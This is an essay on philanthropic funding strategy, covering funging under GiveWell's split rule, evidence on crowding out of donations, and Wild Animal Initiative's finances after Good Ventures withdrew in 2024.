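Suppose a donor gives $100 and x is 25%. Without the gift, $25 of the need disappears in the first year and the funder pays half of the remaining $75, leaving $37.50. In the second year, a quarter of this, about $9.38, disappears, and the funder pays half of the rest. The amounts that disappear, $25, $9.38, $3.52 and so on, add up to $40. The funder would eventually have paid the other $60, so the gift adds $40 of work.

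In general, a share x disappears in the first year. Of each dollar of need that is open at the start of one year, (1 − x)/2 is still open at the start of the next. The effect of an outside dollar is therefore

x + x(1 − x)/2 + x((1 − x)/2)² + … = x / (1 − (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

| Share of open needs lost each year | What a $100 gift adds | What the funder saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.18 | $81.82 |
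| 25% | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| 50% | $66.67 | $33.33 |

Shulman used a 50% split throughout, but the same steps work for any fair share s, and the effect of each donated dollar becomes x/(x + s − xs), where x is the fraction of open needs that disappear each year. If that fraction is a quarter, raising the funder's share from 50% to 80% cuts the effect of a $100 gift from $40 to about $29. Hoffman had wanted Good Ventures to pay at least 80%, which would have given the charities more money but reduced the effect of each outside gift.

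The formula leaves out the benefit of meeting a need sooner, except for the chance that the need would have disappeared. It may therefore undervalue a gift that protects children from malaria this year instead of next. It also requires a value for x, which Shulman did not estimate for any charity, though he thought that some of GiveWell's charities had gaps that at least partly carried over.

Under GiveWell's actual formula, filling a gap that would otherwise have remained the next year could have reduced the next grant only if GiveWell would still have counted that gap among the excellent opportunities for individual donors, and if half of that pool was larger than the "must-fund" gaps. Both conditions held for the Against Malaria Foundation's most urgent remaining gap in 2015. If the formula and all the other gaps had stayed the same in 2016, a dollar given toward that gap could have cut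 the next grant by 50 cents.

Good Ventures dropped the formula before this could happen. In his update that December, Karnofsky promised a separate account of the coordination problem but did not address Shulman's objection.

### Ways to repair the split

Shulman suggested the funder could pay half of only the new part of each year's gap. In the example with $100 million of new needs a year, it would pay $50 million every year. A gift toward an old need would no longer reduce the next grant, but old needs would stay open until someone else paid for them.

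Another option was for the funder to estimate how much each gift saves it and offset that saving, perhaps by matching. The match would have to be large, because the matching money also fills gaps that the funder might have paid for later. When a $1 gift adds only 40 cents, it takes $2.50 of early money to add a full dollar, so the funder would have to match each outside dollar with $1.50. If only 10% of unmet needs disappear each year, the match would have to be $4.50.

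Shulman admitted that either fix would give the funder less control over total funding in the short run, which would increase the risk of a less than ideal allocation. GiveWell had rejected matching in 2015 for much the same reason.

He also raised the option of Good Ventures filling gaps like the Against Malaria Foundation's and leaving individuals to support GiveDirectly, or future charities that could use far more money. A commenter, Avi, worried that this would put off people who preferred bed nets to cash transfers. Shulman replied that he meant only that Good Ventures could do this, not that it should. He was firmer that GiveWell, whatever rule it used next, should revisit its past assurances that the split would avoid funging.

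Another commenter, Ryan, pointed out that the effect can reverse when a charity is growing. If a very young organisation raises more money this year, it will probably need more next year, so an early gift may increase a later grant.

Suppose a $100,000 gift lets a charity hire two researchers a year earlier than it otherwise could. The charity needs $100,000 for their salaries next year with or without the gift, so a funder that pays half of the charity's funding gap has no reason to cut its grant, and the gift keeps its full effect. If the charity would otherwise have abandoned the plan, the gift makes next year's gap $100,000 larger, and the funder pays $50,000 more.

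Shulman agreed, and said he had thought of growth as one factor in how quickly opportunities disappear. But growth deserves separate treatment, because a gift that helps a charity grow can draw in extra money, while in his formula a gift can never add more than its own size, even if every open need disappears within the year. Carryover is therefore a bigger problem for a charity that buys a fixed stock of supplies than for one that mainly hires people.

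### What the funder's money would have done elsewhere

A gift to a charity can also affect a foundation's other grants. If the gift replaces foundation money, the foundation can spend that money on other grants, and if it draws in more foundation money, less is left for them. The reader whom GiveWell reassured in 2015 had made the first point himself, arguing that if Good Ventures had set aside a certain sum for good charities, his gift would add to that pool even if it displaced a grant.

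The following arithmetic is not taken from GiveWell or its critics, but it puts both effects on the same scale. Let a dollar at the charity do 1 unit of good, and let the funder's dollar do v units wherever else it would go. An outside dollar changes the charity's total by 1 + r and the funder's other spending by −r. The good it does is

(1 + r) − rv = 1 + r(1 − v).

Under filling, r is −1 and an outside dollar is worth v. When the outside dollar draws in one funder dollar, r is 1 and the outside dollar is worth 1 + (1 − v). If the funder's money is nearly as useful elsewhere, with v = 0.9, the two values are 0.9 and 1.1. The good done differs by only 0.2, even though the charity gains two dollars in the second case and nothing in the first.

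| What an outside dollar does to the funder's grant | v = 0 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 | v = 1 | v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by $1 (filling) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cuts it by 60 cents over time (annual split, 25% of needs lost a year) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Leaves it unchanged (one-off split) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds $1 (50% limit that holds the funder back) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
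| Adds $2 (two-thirds limit that holds the funder back) | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |

Shulman's objection looks much less serious in the v = 0.9 column. The gift adds only 40 cents to what the charity achieves, but the other 60 cents goes to work that is nearly as good. He was still right to object to the assurance, because GiveWell had promised donors that their money would help a particular charity.

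GiveWell uses the same reasoning when charities draw in government money. In a 2018 example, GiveWell imagined a charity that spends $5,000 on "magic pills", which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money.

Counting everyone's costs equally gives $10 per life saved. From 2014 to 2016 GiveWell would have counted only half of the government's costs, which gives $7.50. The method it adopted in 2017 counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost, but subtracts the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, which gives about $6.67 for each of the remaining 750.

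The government's money would do half as much good in its other use, so v is 0.5 and the formula above gives 1.5. Dividing $10 by 1.5 also gives $6.67. A fundraiser could advertise $5 per life by crediting the charity with all 1,000 lives, but that would treat the government's money as free.

Leverage therefore depends on how much less good the money would otherwise do. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* applies this idea to persuading philanthropists. Moving a dollar from a use worth 1 unit to one worth 10 gains as much as moving it from a use worth 101 to one worth 110, and there are many more chances to make the first kind of move.

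The value of displaced money in its next use, v, can vary greatly between funders, and displacing another funder greatly reduces a dollar's value mainly when v is low. For preventive malaria drugs, GiveWell estimated that money displaced from the Global Fund would do about 14% as much good in its next use, and money displaced from governments about 5%. With a 65% chance that another malaria funder would have paid for the programme in Togo, a dollar from GiveWell keeps about 44% of its value (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14). If the displaced money were 90% as useful elsewhere, the dollar would keep 93.5%.

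Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that Open Philanthropy's next choice was about as good as the grant a small donor might replace. In *Despite billions of extra funding* (2021), he considered a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million. Either the centre would have another $1,000, which would do about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy, or Open Philanthropy would give it $1,000 less next time and fund something similar. Todd used this to reassure small donors that their gifts still mattered. But if v is 1, every rule in the table gives the same result, so leverage adds nothing.

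One reader thought topping up such a grant might do slightly more good per dollar than Open Philanthropy's usual last grant, if Open Philanthropy had stopped because it wanted the centre to have other donors and not because the next dollar there was less useful. Todd found this plausible. Basnak gave a similar account of Coefficient Giving, saying that when it pays for only part of a group's budget, donors can assume it considers the group good enough to fund at its full projected budget.

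That would put v below 1, although her team mostly judges groups by the average value of their spending. If the first 80% of a budget does 10 units of good per dollar and the last 20% does none, the average is still 8 units per dollar. Basnak argued that small groups often have an unusually valuable next hire, so a small group's next dollar may do more good than its average dollar.

Another of Todd's readers was much more pessimistic. Open Philanthropy was giving away less than 2% of its endowment a year, which the reader took as a sign that it could not find other grants of similar quality. If a small donor's gift saved Open Philanthropy money, that money might then sit unused. A research group might also have hired everyone worth hiring, in which case more money would not help it much. Todd replied that groups can nearly always find something useful to do with 1% more money, and that $1,000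 made little difference to the margin when the wider community was giving about $400 million a year.

Todd's answer is more convincing for large fields than for a small research group that cannot find another good employee. But unspent money is not necessarily wasted, because Good Ventures' founders plan to give it away eventually. The relevant v is the value of the last dollar they give, however many years away that is. Karnofsky's rough illustration in 2016 put it at 1.72 or more, counting a dollar to GiveWell's top charities as 1. At 1.72, a one-dollar gift that drew one Good Ventures dollar into those charities would be worth only 0.28, and a gift that displaced one would be worth 1.72. That figure implies what Hoffman called the "bold claim", that Good Ventures would do more good by giving the top charities less, so a donor who believed it should have avoided drawing Good Ventures money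 into them.

A donor also has to use his own estimate of v, not the funder's. Some of GiveWell's donors disliked Good Ventures' other grants. A donor who thought those grants achieved nothing would consider his gift worthless under filling and worth twice its amount under a strict 50% limit. Leverage matters less to donors who value the funder's other grants more highly. If a donor thinks v is 0.9, he should value a $100,000 gift under the soft limit above at only $101,000, even though it is expected to bring the charity $110,000. He would do better to choose a charity that was 2% better and offered no leverage.

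## Do other donors give less when a large funder pays in full?

In 2015, GiveWell decided against having Good Ventures fill charities' funding gaps completely, because it expected individuals to stop giving to charities whose gaps Good Ventures would always close. No study seems to have tested that directly. But economists have studied a similar question for decades, whether private donations fall when a government gives a charity a grant, and a few have recently looked at very large private gifts. Some of these studies found that other people's giving fell by most of the grant's value, while others found that it rose. Where giving fell, it was often mainly because the charity had cut its fundraising.

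### Why donors might stop giving

Suppose Maria gives a food bank $1,000 a year only because she wants it to feed more people. If the government raises her taxes by $1,000 and passes the money to the food bank, she can stop giving, and both she and the food bank will have as much money as before. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, calls donors like Maria "pure altruists". If every donor is a pure altruist, the grant adds nothing to the food bank's budget. A foundation's grant doesn't cost Maria anything, so she might keep giving a little, but she has much the same reason to cut back.

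If Maria also enjoys the act of giving, which Ali described to GiveWell as a "warm glow", she will cut back less, because someone else's money is a poor substitute for her own. A donor who gives only for the warm glow won't give less because of the grant, and neither will a pure altruist who never hears about it.

People do behave rather like pure altruists in laboratory experiments. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reports that tax-funded contributions largely replace voluntary ones in these experiments, but that there is hardly any evidence of this elsewhere. The meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* found that about two thirds of earlier estimates were negative, meaning that donations were lower where government support was higher. A 2026 research note from ERNOP, a European network of philanthropy researchers,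 reports no effect in either direction and suggests that donors have a fairly fixed budget for charity. If they do, someone who stops giving to a fully funded charity will probably give the money to another one. The harm then depends on how good the second charity is, which Hoffman and Karnofsky disagreed about.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their methods. After a hurricane, both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison makes it look as if grants attract donations. Meer and Tajali (2021), in *Charitable Giving Responses to Education Budgets*, faced the same problem when they studied DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for their classrooms. Donations at first seemed to rise with school budgets. After correcting for factors that affect both budgets and donations, Meer and Tajali found that larger budgets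 reduced donations, though by very little compared with the extra school spending.

### When the charity stops asking

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) separated donors' reactions to grants from charities' own. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, more than half of them in human services. Because an event such as a hurricane can increase both grants and donations, they relied on changes in the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affect how much grant money charities receive but probably not local people's generosity.

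A simple comparison suggested that a $1,000 grant raised private donations by $25. After the correction, the same grant reduced them by $757. Andreoni and Payne explained this fall in two steps:

- The charity spent about $141 less on fundraising. Each fundraising dollar brought in about $5.64, so this cost it about $798 in donations.
- The remaining effect, which they attributed to donors' direct response to the grant, was a gain of $41.

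The charity could still spend about $384 more on its work, because the $1,000 grant and the $141 it saved on fundraising exceeded the $757 it lost in donations.

These figures are very imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $180 to $1,340 for the fall. Adding environmental charities to the sample raised the estimate to $1,262, and leaving out crime and law charities lowered it to $548. Congressional seniority was also a fairly weak predictor of grants. The results changed a great deal when Andreoni and Payne included the 3,950 charities that had reported fundraising costs in only one year. But reduced fundraising explained at least 72% of the fall in every version of the sample they reported.

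Andreoni describes a similar result from more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Private giving fell by nearly the full amount of government grants, and 64% of the fall came from reduced fundraising. Direct gifts from individuals rose, and the fall in individual giving came entirely from events such as gala dinners, which raise money only if the charity holds them.

Andreoni explains that most charities set a target for the year and stop raising money when they reach it, even if they could raise another $5 by spending $1. Their managers may also dislike fundraising, and watchdogs give charities lower ratings for spending too much on it. Open Philanthropy expected something like this when it forecast that the Centre for Effective Altruism would raise less from other donors after its 2017 grant.

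Charities can raise much less when they don't ask for donations. In an experiment outside an American grocery store, Salvation Army bell ringers either stood silently or said "Please give today." Speaking nearly doubled donations when they covered both main doors. When they covered only one, speaking increased traffic through the other door by 30%, so some shoppers went out of their way to avoid being asked.

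If donors leave because a funder pays for everything, the funder can pay less or announce a fixed grant before donors decide whether to give. If donations fall because the charity stops fundraising, the funder could pay in full and require it to continue, as Andreoni and Payne proposed for government grants. By their estimates, a charity that kept up its fundraising would keep its existing donations and gain about $41 for every $1,000 of grant. A budget-share limit also gives a charity a reason to keep fundraising, but if the fundraising fails, the charity loses the funder's money as well.

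GiveWell's position in 2015 was more awkward, because it did much of the work of asking donors to support its top charities. If Good Ventures had funded those charities in full, GiveWell would have stopped asking, and individuals could have stopped giving even if nobody objected to Good Ventures' role. Telling the Against Malaria Foundation to hire more fundraisers would have only partly solved the problem.

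### Why a large gift can attract other donors

If a charity needs a new building and no single donor can cover the cost, everyone may hold back for fear that the others won't give and the building won't be finished. According to Andreoni, fundraisers often deal with this by collecting about 30% of the money from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. He adds that a field experiment by List and Lucking-Reiley in a university's fundraising campaign confirmed his theory about these early gifts, known as "seed money".

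Smaller donors can also take a large gift as a sign that a charity is good. A charity will praise itself whether or not it is good, but a donor who gives it millions has presumably looked at it carefully and has something to lose by being wrong.

Karlan and List (2012), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, tested this with an international development charity. Some people received an offer of a matching grant from the Gates Foundation, and others from an anonymous donor. The named match raised more money, especially from people who had given to other poverty charities that the Gates Foundation supported. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run experiments on poverty, reports that people whose letter mentioned the match were 80% more likely to give than people whose letter did not, but only about 0.5% of the latter gave anything. The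 average gift did not change. Karlan and List thought the foundation's name had signaled quality, although they could not rule out other explanations.

Matching itself has less effect on what people give from their own pockets. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates, from 26 experimental papers on matches and rebates, of how much the total a charity receives changes as the cost of giving it a dollar falls. The average for matching was −2.44. A one-for-one match halves the cost, so the total would rise by 122% (2.44 × 0.5). Half of the new total is the match, so donors' own gifts would rise by only about 11%. The paper also found signs of publication bias across matches and rebates together, and correcting for it weakened the average effect. At −2, a one-for-one match would leave donors' own gifts unchanged.

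*How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that seed money increases giving but that making a match more generous does not. On that evidence, Good Ventures lost little by rejecting a match in 2015 and announcing its grants early instead.

In a preprint by René Bekkers and colleagues, only about 60% of replications of charitable giving studies reached the same conclusion as the original study (described in Lake 2026, *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*). The effects of asking people directly, matching donations, and showing donors that their gift could help a campaign reach its target all replicated fairly well. The effect of telling people what most others give did not, though that is a weaker signal than a grant from an expert funder.

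Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied much larger grants in Britain, using more than 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for National Lottery grants of over £60,000. A panel scored each application, and sometimes a charity won a grant while another with a similar or slightly better score did not. Winning raised a charity's total income, and it also seemed to bring in extra money from other sources. The evidence for this was strongest among charities with incomes below £1 million, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award.

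The closest comparison with Good Ventures is MacKenzie Scott, who has given away more than $19 billion, much of it in surprise gifts that charities could spend as they liked. Walsh studied 567 charities that received such gifts from 2020 to 2022. The gifts averaged $8.4 million, or 97% of the recipients' 2019 revenue. Walsh matched each recipient to four charities with similar finances and compared how their income changed. Within two years, the recipients had received additional contributions worth 64% of the average gift, or about $5.4 million each.

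Scott's researchers may have picked charities that other donors were about to discover anyway, and matching on past finances cannot fully rule this out. But recipients' accounts also point to a gain. In *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed the leaders of 813 recipients for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group. The Center had received $10 million from Scott but used other donors' money for the study. Half of the leaders said the gift had made fundraising easier, and 13% said harder. Only 7% said a funder had told them it was stopping its support because of Scott's gift.

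The charities also spent more on fundraising. Their median spending was 40% higher two years after the gift, while it barely changed at similar charities. Many leaders used the gift to show other funders that their organisation was credible. The charities Andreoni and Payne studied cut their fundraising instead, which may explain much of the difference in what they raised.

Neither Scott nor the National Lottery promised to fill a charity's funding gap the next year. Donors who saw a Scott gift therefore had little reason to think that their own donations would reduce what she gave. Good Ventures would have given donors that reason by filling the gap every December, though Ali thought they might take a couple of years to notice. The Scott studies show that one very large gift need not drive other donors away, but they are less informative about a funder that always pays the remainder.

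### Open Philanthropy and the farmed-animal charities

When Open Philanthropy made its first grants for farmed animals in 2016, Animal Charity Evaluators had to decide whether to send its donors elsewhere. It estimated each charity's room for more funding partly by assuming the charity would raise about as much as it had the year before, which could be badly wrong after a single large grant.

The effect depended on the kind of grant. Animal Charity Evaluators thought money for one programme usually left room for growth in the charity's other work, while a grant for general support might cover everything the charity could do. The Humane League, one of Animal Charity Evaluators' Top Charities, received a general support grant from Open Philanthropy in late 2016. Together with Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, it made up a substantial part of the group's budget. If Open Philanthropy was willing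 to fill any remaining gap, a recommendation from Animal Charity Evaluators might add little, and another charity might need it more.

Open Philanthropy did not want to drive other donors away, so Animal Charity Evaluators also worried that if it stopped recommending charities after Open Philanthropy funded them, the funder might give less to those charities, or to animal charities in general. The evaluator decided that in most cases its recommendations should be largely independent of what it expected large funders to do. It would still remove a charity from its top list if the charity had more money than it could use well in the near future.

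An adviser made this decision, and there are no figures for what its donors did. But it shows that donors can withdraw all at once. If an evaluator changes its list, thousands of people may move their money without knowing that a large funder was the reason.

### Donors to AI safety

Andreoni and Payne thought the donors they studied either didn't know when a charity's grants rose or fell, or weren't discouraged by it. The few people who fund AI safety are more likely to know, and many of them care more about what an organisation achieves than about having paid for it. They are more like Maria than the average donor is, so the laboratory results may predict their behaviour better than studies of food banks and housing charities do. Some possible donors to GiveWell and the Good Food Institute had already reasoned as Maria would.

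Someone new to AI safety may learn much more from a Coefficient Giving grant than a donor who has followed the research for years would. An organisation that raises its money through a few conversations with rich donors can stop asking without any visible cut in its fundraising budget.

Researchers could separate these effects with better data. In *"B" is for "Big Gifts"*, Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026) used confidential American tax forms on which charities list anyone who gives them about $5,000 or more in a year. The forms show which large donors gave to which charities over time, and the data cover nearly all electronic and paper filings from 2020 on. With similar access, researchers could see whether an AI safety group's other donors kept giving to it after a large grant from Coefficient Giving, moved to another group, or stopped giving to the field.

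They would also need a fair comparison, ideally with groups that Coefficient Giving had almost funded, as in the British lottery study. They would have to ask each group how much time it spent approaching donors before and after the grant. The tax forms leave out smaller donors and foreign charities, and the source of a gift made through a donor-advised fund may be unknown. There are also few AI safety groups. Andreoni and Payne studied 8,062 charities and still could not tell whether a $1,000 grant cost a charity $200 in other donations or $1,300, so a study of AI safety groups could probably detect only a very large effect.

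## Is a charity worse off when one funder pays for most of it?

A large grant can leave a charity worse off even if no other donor gives less because of it. The charity may stop telling its funder the truth, and it may have to lay off half its staff if the funder changes its mind. But finding many donors takes money and time, and a charity with one generous funder can spend both on its work.

### Telling a funder what it wants to hear

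Open Philanthropy has published some of its guidance for programme officers, the staff who choose grants. Officers got little criticism from potential grantees, who often feared that criticism could put their funding at risk. Open Philanthropy encouraged officers to ask for it directly, for instance by asking what someone would say when complaining about Open Philanthropy by the water cooler. It also told officers to seek out people too powerful to care what Open Philanthropy thought, and it surveyed grantees anonymously.

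A funder can also end up managing a charity without meaning to. If an officer remarks that an activity would be useful, the grantee occasionally comes back with a major proposal to do it, even when it has good reasons to think the idea is bad. So officers try to make clear when they are only thinking aloud. Charities also invite officers to brainstorm and to sit on their boards, and Open Philanthropy has learned that these invitations are often really about fundraising.

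Open Philanthropy did not connect any of this with its share of a charity's budget, and an applicant who has never had a grant may be just as afraid to criticise. But the share does affect how much a charity risks by disagreeing. A charity that gets 10% of its income from a funder can ignore the funder's bad idea and survive losing the money, while one that gets 90% probably can't. A 50% limit helps less than it seems to, because few charities can afford to lose half their income either.

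Other donors can provide the outside check Karnofsky wanted only if they investigate the charity themselves instead of relying on Open Philanthropy's investigations.

### The price of having many donors

Wild Animal Initiative, an American charity that conducts and funds research on wild animal welfare, has published unusually detailed plans for finding new donors. For 2026, it wanted to hire someone to approach foundations. It expected this person to bring in at least half of their salary in the first year and four times their salary in the second. The post might lose money at first but should pay for itself later.

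The charity also hoped to start a prize competition for better rodent contraceptives, which could replace poison. A scientific meeting to plan the competition would cost $169,000. A version that would also attract rich donors would cost $240,000, partly because the charity's partner had found that these donors were more likely to come to places like the Galápagos. A charity with one willing funder would not have to spend the extra $71,000 on finding donors.

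New donors may also want different things. Wild Animal Initiative hoped that pesticide producers, island conservation groups and funders in cities with too many rats would pay for the prize. All of them could support a good contraceptive, but none is mainly concerned with rat welfare. A charity with several such donors may have to satisfy all of them instead of just one funder.

Most charities that became very large raised the bulk of their money from one type of funder, such as government or corporations. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) found this pattern among the 144 US nonprofits that had reached $50 million in annual revenue, out of more than 200,000 opened since 1970. Bridgespan (2016), a consultancy for nonprofits, repeated the study with a larger group and found that more than 90% had grown this way. The latest update, *Funding Strategies of Large US Nonprofits*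 (Kelley, Isom and colleagues, 2024), again put the figure above 90%, with a growing share relying mainly on philanthropy.

These studies describe charities that succeeded. Perhaps most small charities that failed had also relied on one type of funding, in which case concentration did not improve a charity's chances. Alternatively, specialising may help a charity learn what one kind of funder wants.

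A single type of funding can come from many donors. A charity that relies on government contracts might have contracts with 40 cities, and one that relies on philanthropy might have 10,000 supporters. The closest evidence on single donors comes from Shelterforce (2012), a community development magazine, which reported that a number of the fastest-growing nonprofits had received big philanthropic investments from a single source early on. This supports making a large grant to get a charity started, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the same funder should still be paying for most of the work ten years later.

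### What research on charity finances can tell us

Studies disagree about whether charities with several sources of income are financially healthier. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding* (2019) cites a large body of work in which diversification made charities' finances less vulnerable and less volatile, along with more recent evidence that it can do harm. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* followed 11,335 American emergency charities from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their financial health.

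The usual argument for diversification is that it helps a charity survive losing a funder. Hager and Hung, who study nonprofits, explain in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* that a charity funded entirely by government contracts may not survive losing them, while one that gets half its money from private grants would have a serious problem but might survive. They also warn that diversification can add risk, because a charity that replaces part of a steady income with several unsteady ones may end up less secure.

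*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested whether charities with more funding sources have lower but steadier income, much as investors expect to give up some return for a steadier portfolio. It concluded that this trade-off should not be assumed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a charity may look for new sources because it is already in trouble, or attract them because it is doing well.

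The usual measure of concentration also fails to show whether a charity depends on one funder, which is the problem a budget-share limit addresses. Researchers square each type of income's share of the total and add up the results. A charity with half its money from government and half from donations scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A charity that lives on donations alone scores 1, whether they come from a single foundation such as Good Ventures or from 10,000 people.

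To see the effect of having more donors, suppose each one has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others.

| Equal donors | Chance of losing at least half of income | Chance of losing all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | almost none |

The charity loses 10% of its income on average in every case. With two donors it is nearly twice as likely to have a bad year as with one, but much less likely to lose everything. A 50% limit may only move a charity from the first row to the second. The larger benefit comes from having many donors, but only if they don't all leave together. Donors who belong to the same movement, read the same research and talk to each other may well leave together.

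### When Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, which tested how much some of its grantees depended on it. It announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Its leaders felt stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they were more convinced by; they did not blame the grantees. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of the work and that having more donors would eventually make the fields healthier.

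The announcement did not list the areas, but a commenter on *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally). Some AI safety work also lost its funding, including that of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong.

Moskovitz said there that even a small area took some of his attention and energy. He had long thought about insect welfare but was not convinced that it deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs did, and he wished someone who felt strongly about it would take over. He also felt responsible for whatever his money led to. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People in the city blamed the couple, although Moskovitz had not even voted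 for him.

He wanted more funders to share these burdens, and he thought "Good Ventures-as-sole-funder" was getting in the way. So being the dominant funder had helped make Good Ventures a less reliable one. A budget-share limit would not have solved this, because a funder can be blamed for a group's actions after a single grant, whatever share of the budget it paid.

Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and Wild Animal Initiative's years of good relations with the staff did not protect it. Several people told Wild Animal Initiative that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective.

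### What happened to Wild Animal Initiative

Open Philanthropy was paying Wild Animal Initiative about $2 million a year, roughly half of its budget. Other donors gave the charity $1.3 million in 2023, down from $1.7 million in 2022. It had drawn on its reserves to keep growing.

The charity had about two years' notice, because Good Ventures honoured Open Philanthropy's last grant, which was $6 million for the three years to 30 June 2026. The charity did not want to wait for the money to run out. If it cut some spending early, its reserves would last longer while it looked for donors.

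Then the Navigation Fund, a grantmaker launched the year before, made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. Cameron Meyer Shorb, Wild Animal Initiative's executive director, described the commitment in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. For his charity, it meant about $1 million to cover the six months after its old grant ended. The fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to continue. Meyer Shorb thought it would probably fund his charity through 2027 but probably not through 2028.

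New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program, a small academic centre, also lost Open Philanthropy's support. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* records an "exit grant" of $200,000 in July 2024, a last payment to help a grantee adjust. Open Philanthropy's money was due to last until August 2025, and the Navigation Fund gave about $200,000 a year for another year and a half. The programme has since received $150,000 over two years for a project on local development, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients*. Some new money also went to work on invertebrates. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* describes a grant to pay for the leader of a programme on shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals.

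Much of the cut fell on university researchers outside Wild Animal Initiative, whose grants were easier to reduce than its own staff. For 2025, it planned to give them $670,000 instead of $2 million. Wild Animal Initiative's *13 new research grants awarded* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the charity gave a total of $727,658 to 13 projects chosen from 400 expressions of interest. The charity itself recovered quite well. By late 2025 it was only $267,000 short of its $4.1 million target for the next year, and it had received its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism.

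Wild Animal Initiative did not think one new funder could replace the security it had lost. It had understood how Open Philanthropy made decisions but knew far less about a funder that had never supported this work. It therefore decided to base its budget partly on how many people gave. It set a target of $240,000 from donors giving $10,000 or less, about 12% more than such donors had given in 2022. If its revenue then grew by 12% a year for five years, it could avoid layoffs, though it would still have to cut its research grants heavily.

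In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was willing to fund work on digital minds again. A group with enough savings to stay open for 18 months might have got its old funder back.

### Would a 50% limit have helped?

Wild Animal Initiative got only about half of its budget from Open Philanthropy, and it still had to plan for large cuts. Limiting Open Philanthropy to 50% of the planned budget would have changed nothing. Limiting it to 50% of the money raised would have been stricter, because it gave $2 million of the $3.3 million the charity received each year, or about 61%. Open Philanthropy would have had to cut its grant to $1.3 million a year, leaving the charity with $700,000 a year less to spend or save before Open Philanthropy's exit.

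The general case is similar. Suppose other donors give a charity $1 million a year, and a large funder supports it for three years and then leaves.

| Arrangement | Funder pays each year | Charity spends each year | Reserves at the end | Time before it must cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $3 million | $4 million | none | none |
| 50% limit on the money raised | $1 million | $2 million | none | none |
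| No limit, but $1 million saved each year | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | 18 months |

In each case the charity is left with $1 million a year from its other donors. The limit reduces the cut from three quarters of the charity's spending to half, but only because the charity was smaller to begin with. The limit would help if it led other donors to give more, but it works like a match, and matching seems to add little or nothing to donors' own gifts.

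Saving $1 million a year gives the charity time to find new donors or shrink gradually. But the funder has to leave money idle and can't easily get it back if the charity does badly. A long grant has a similar effect without building up savings. If Open Philanthropy had funded Wild Animal Initiative one year at a time, the money could have run out a year or two earlier. An exit grant also gives the charity time, but the charity has to trust the funder to offer one after deciding to leave.

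A commenter in the *Linkpost* discussion thought a departing funder owed its grantees more patience if it had helped build their field. He compared this to American rules that require more notice for a mass layoff, because many people from one place will be looking for the same jobs. Several charities were now looking for the same kind of donor. Wild Animal Initiative knew of only one other funder, the Navigation Fund, that had some interest in its approach and could give as much as Open Philanthropy. If every charity in a field gets half its money from the same funder, they can all lose half their income in the same month, even though each is within the limit.

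Funders could also pay charities to find other donors, since a limit on one funder's share means a charity needs more donors but doesn't provide money to look for them. Another commenter noted that effective altruism groups usually get a $200,000 grant for work that costs $200,000, which leaves nothing for fundraising, while growing companies may spend 20% to 60% of their costs on sales and marketing.

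### The public support test

American tax law also discourages a charity from relying on one foundation. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes the main test, under which a charity generally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. A charity that fails may lose its status as a public charity and become a private foundation, which has to follow stricter rules. (Charities that earn much of their income from fees can use a different version of the test.)

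A large gift counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total. Suppose a charity receives $3 million over the five years. A foundation gives $2.4 million, and small donors give the other $600,000. Two per cent of $3 million is $60,000, so the charity's public support is

$600,000 + $60,000 = $660,000, or 22% of the total.

That is below one third, but the charity may still pass a second test, which requires more than 10%. It then also has to convince the IRS that, taking everything into account, it usually gets a large part of its income from the public or government.

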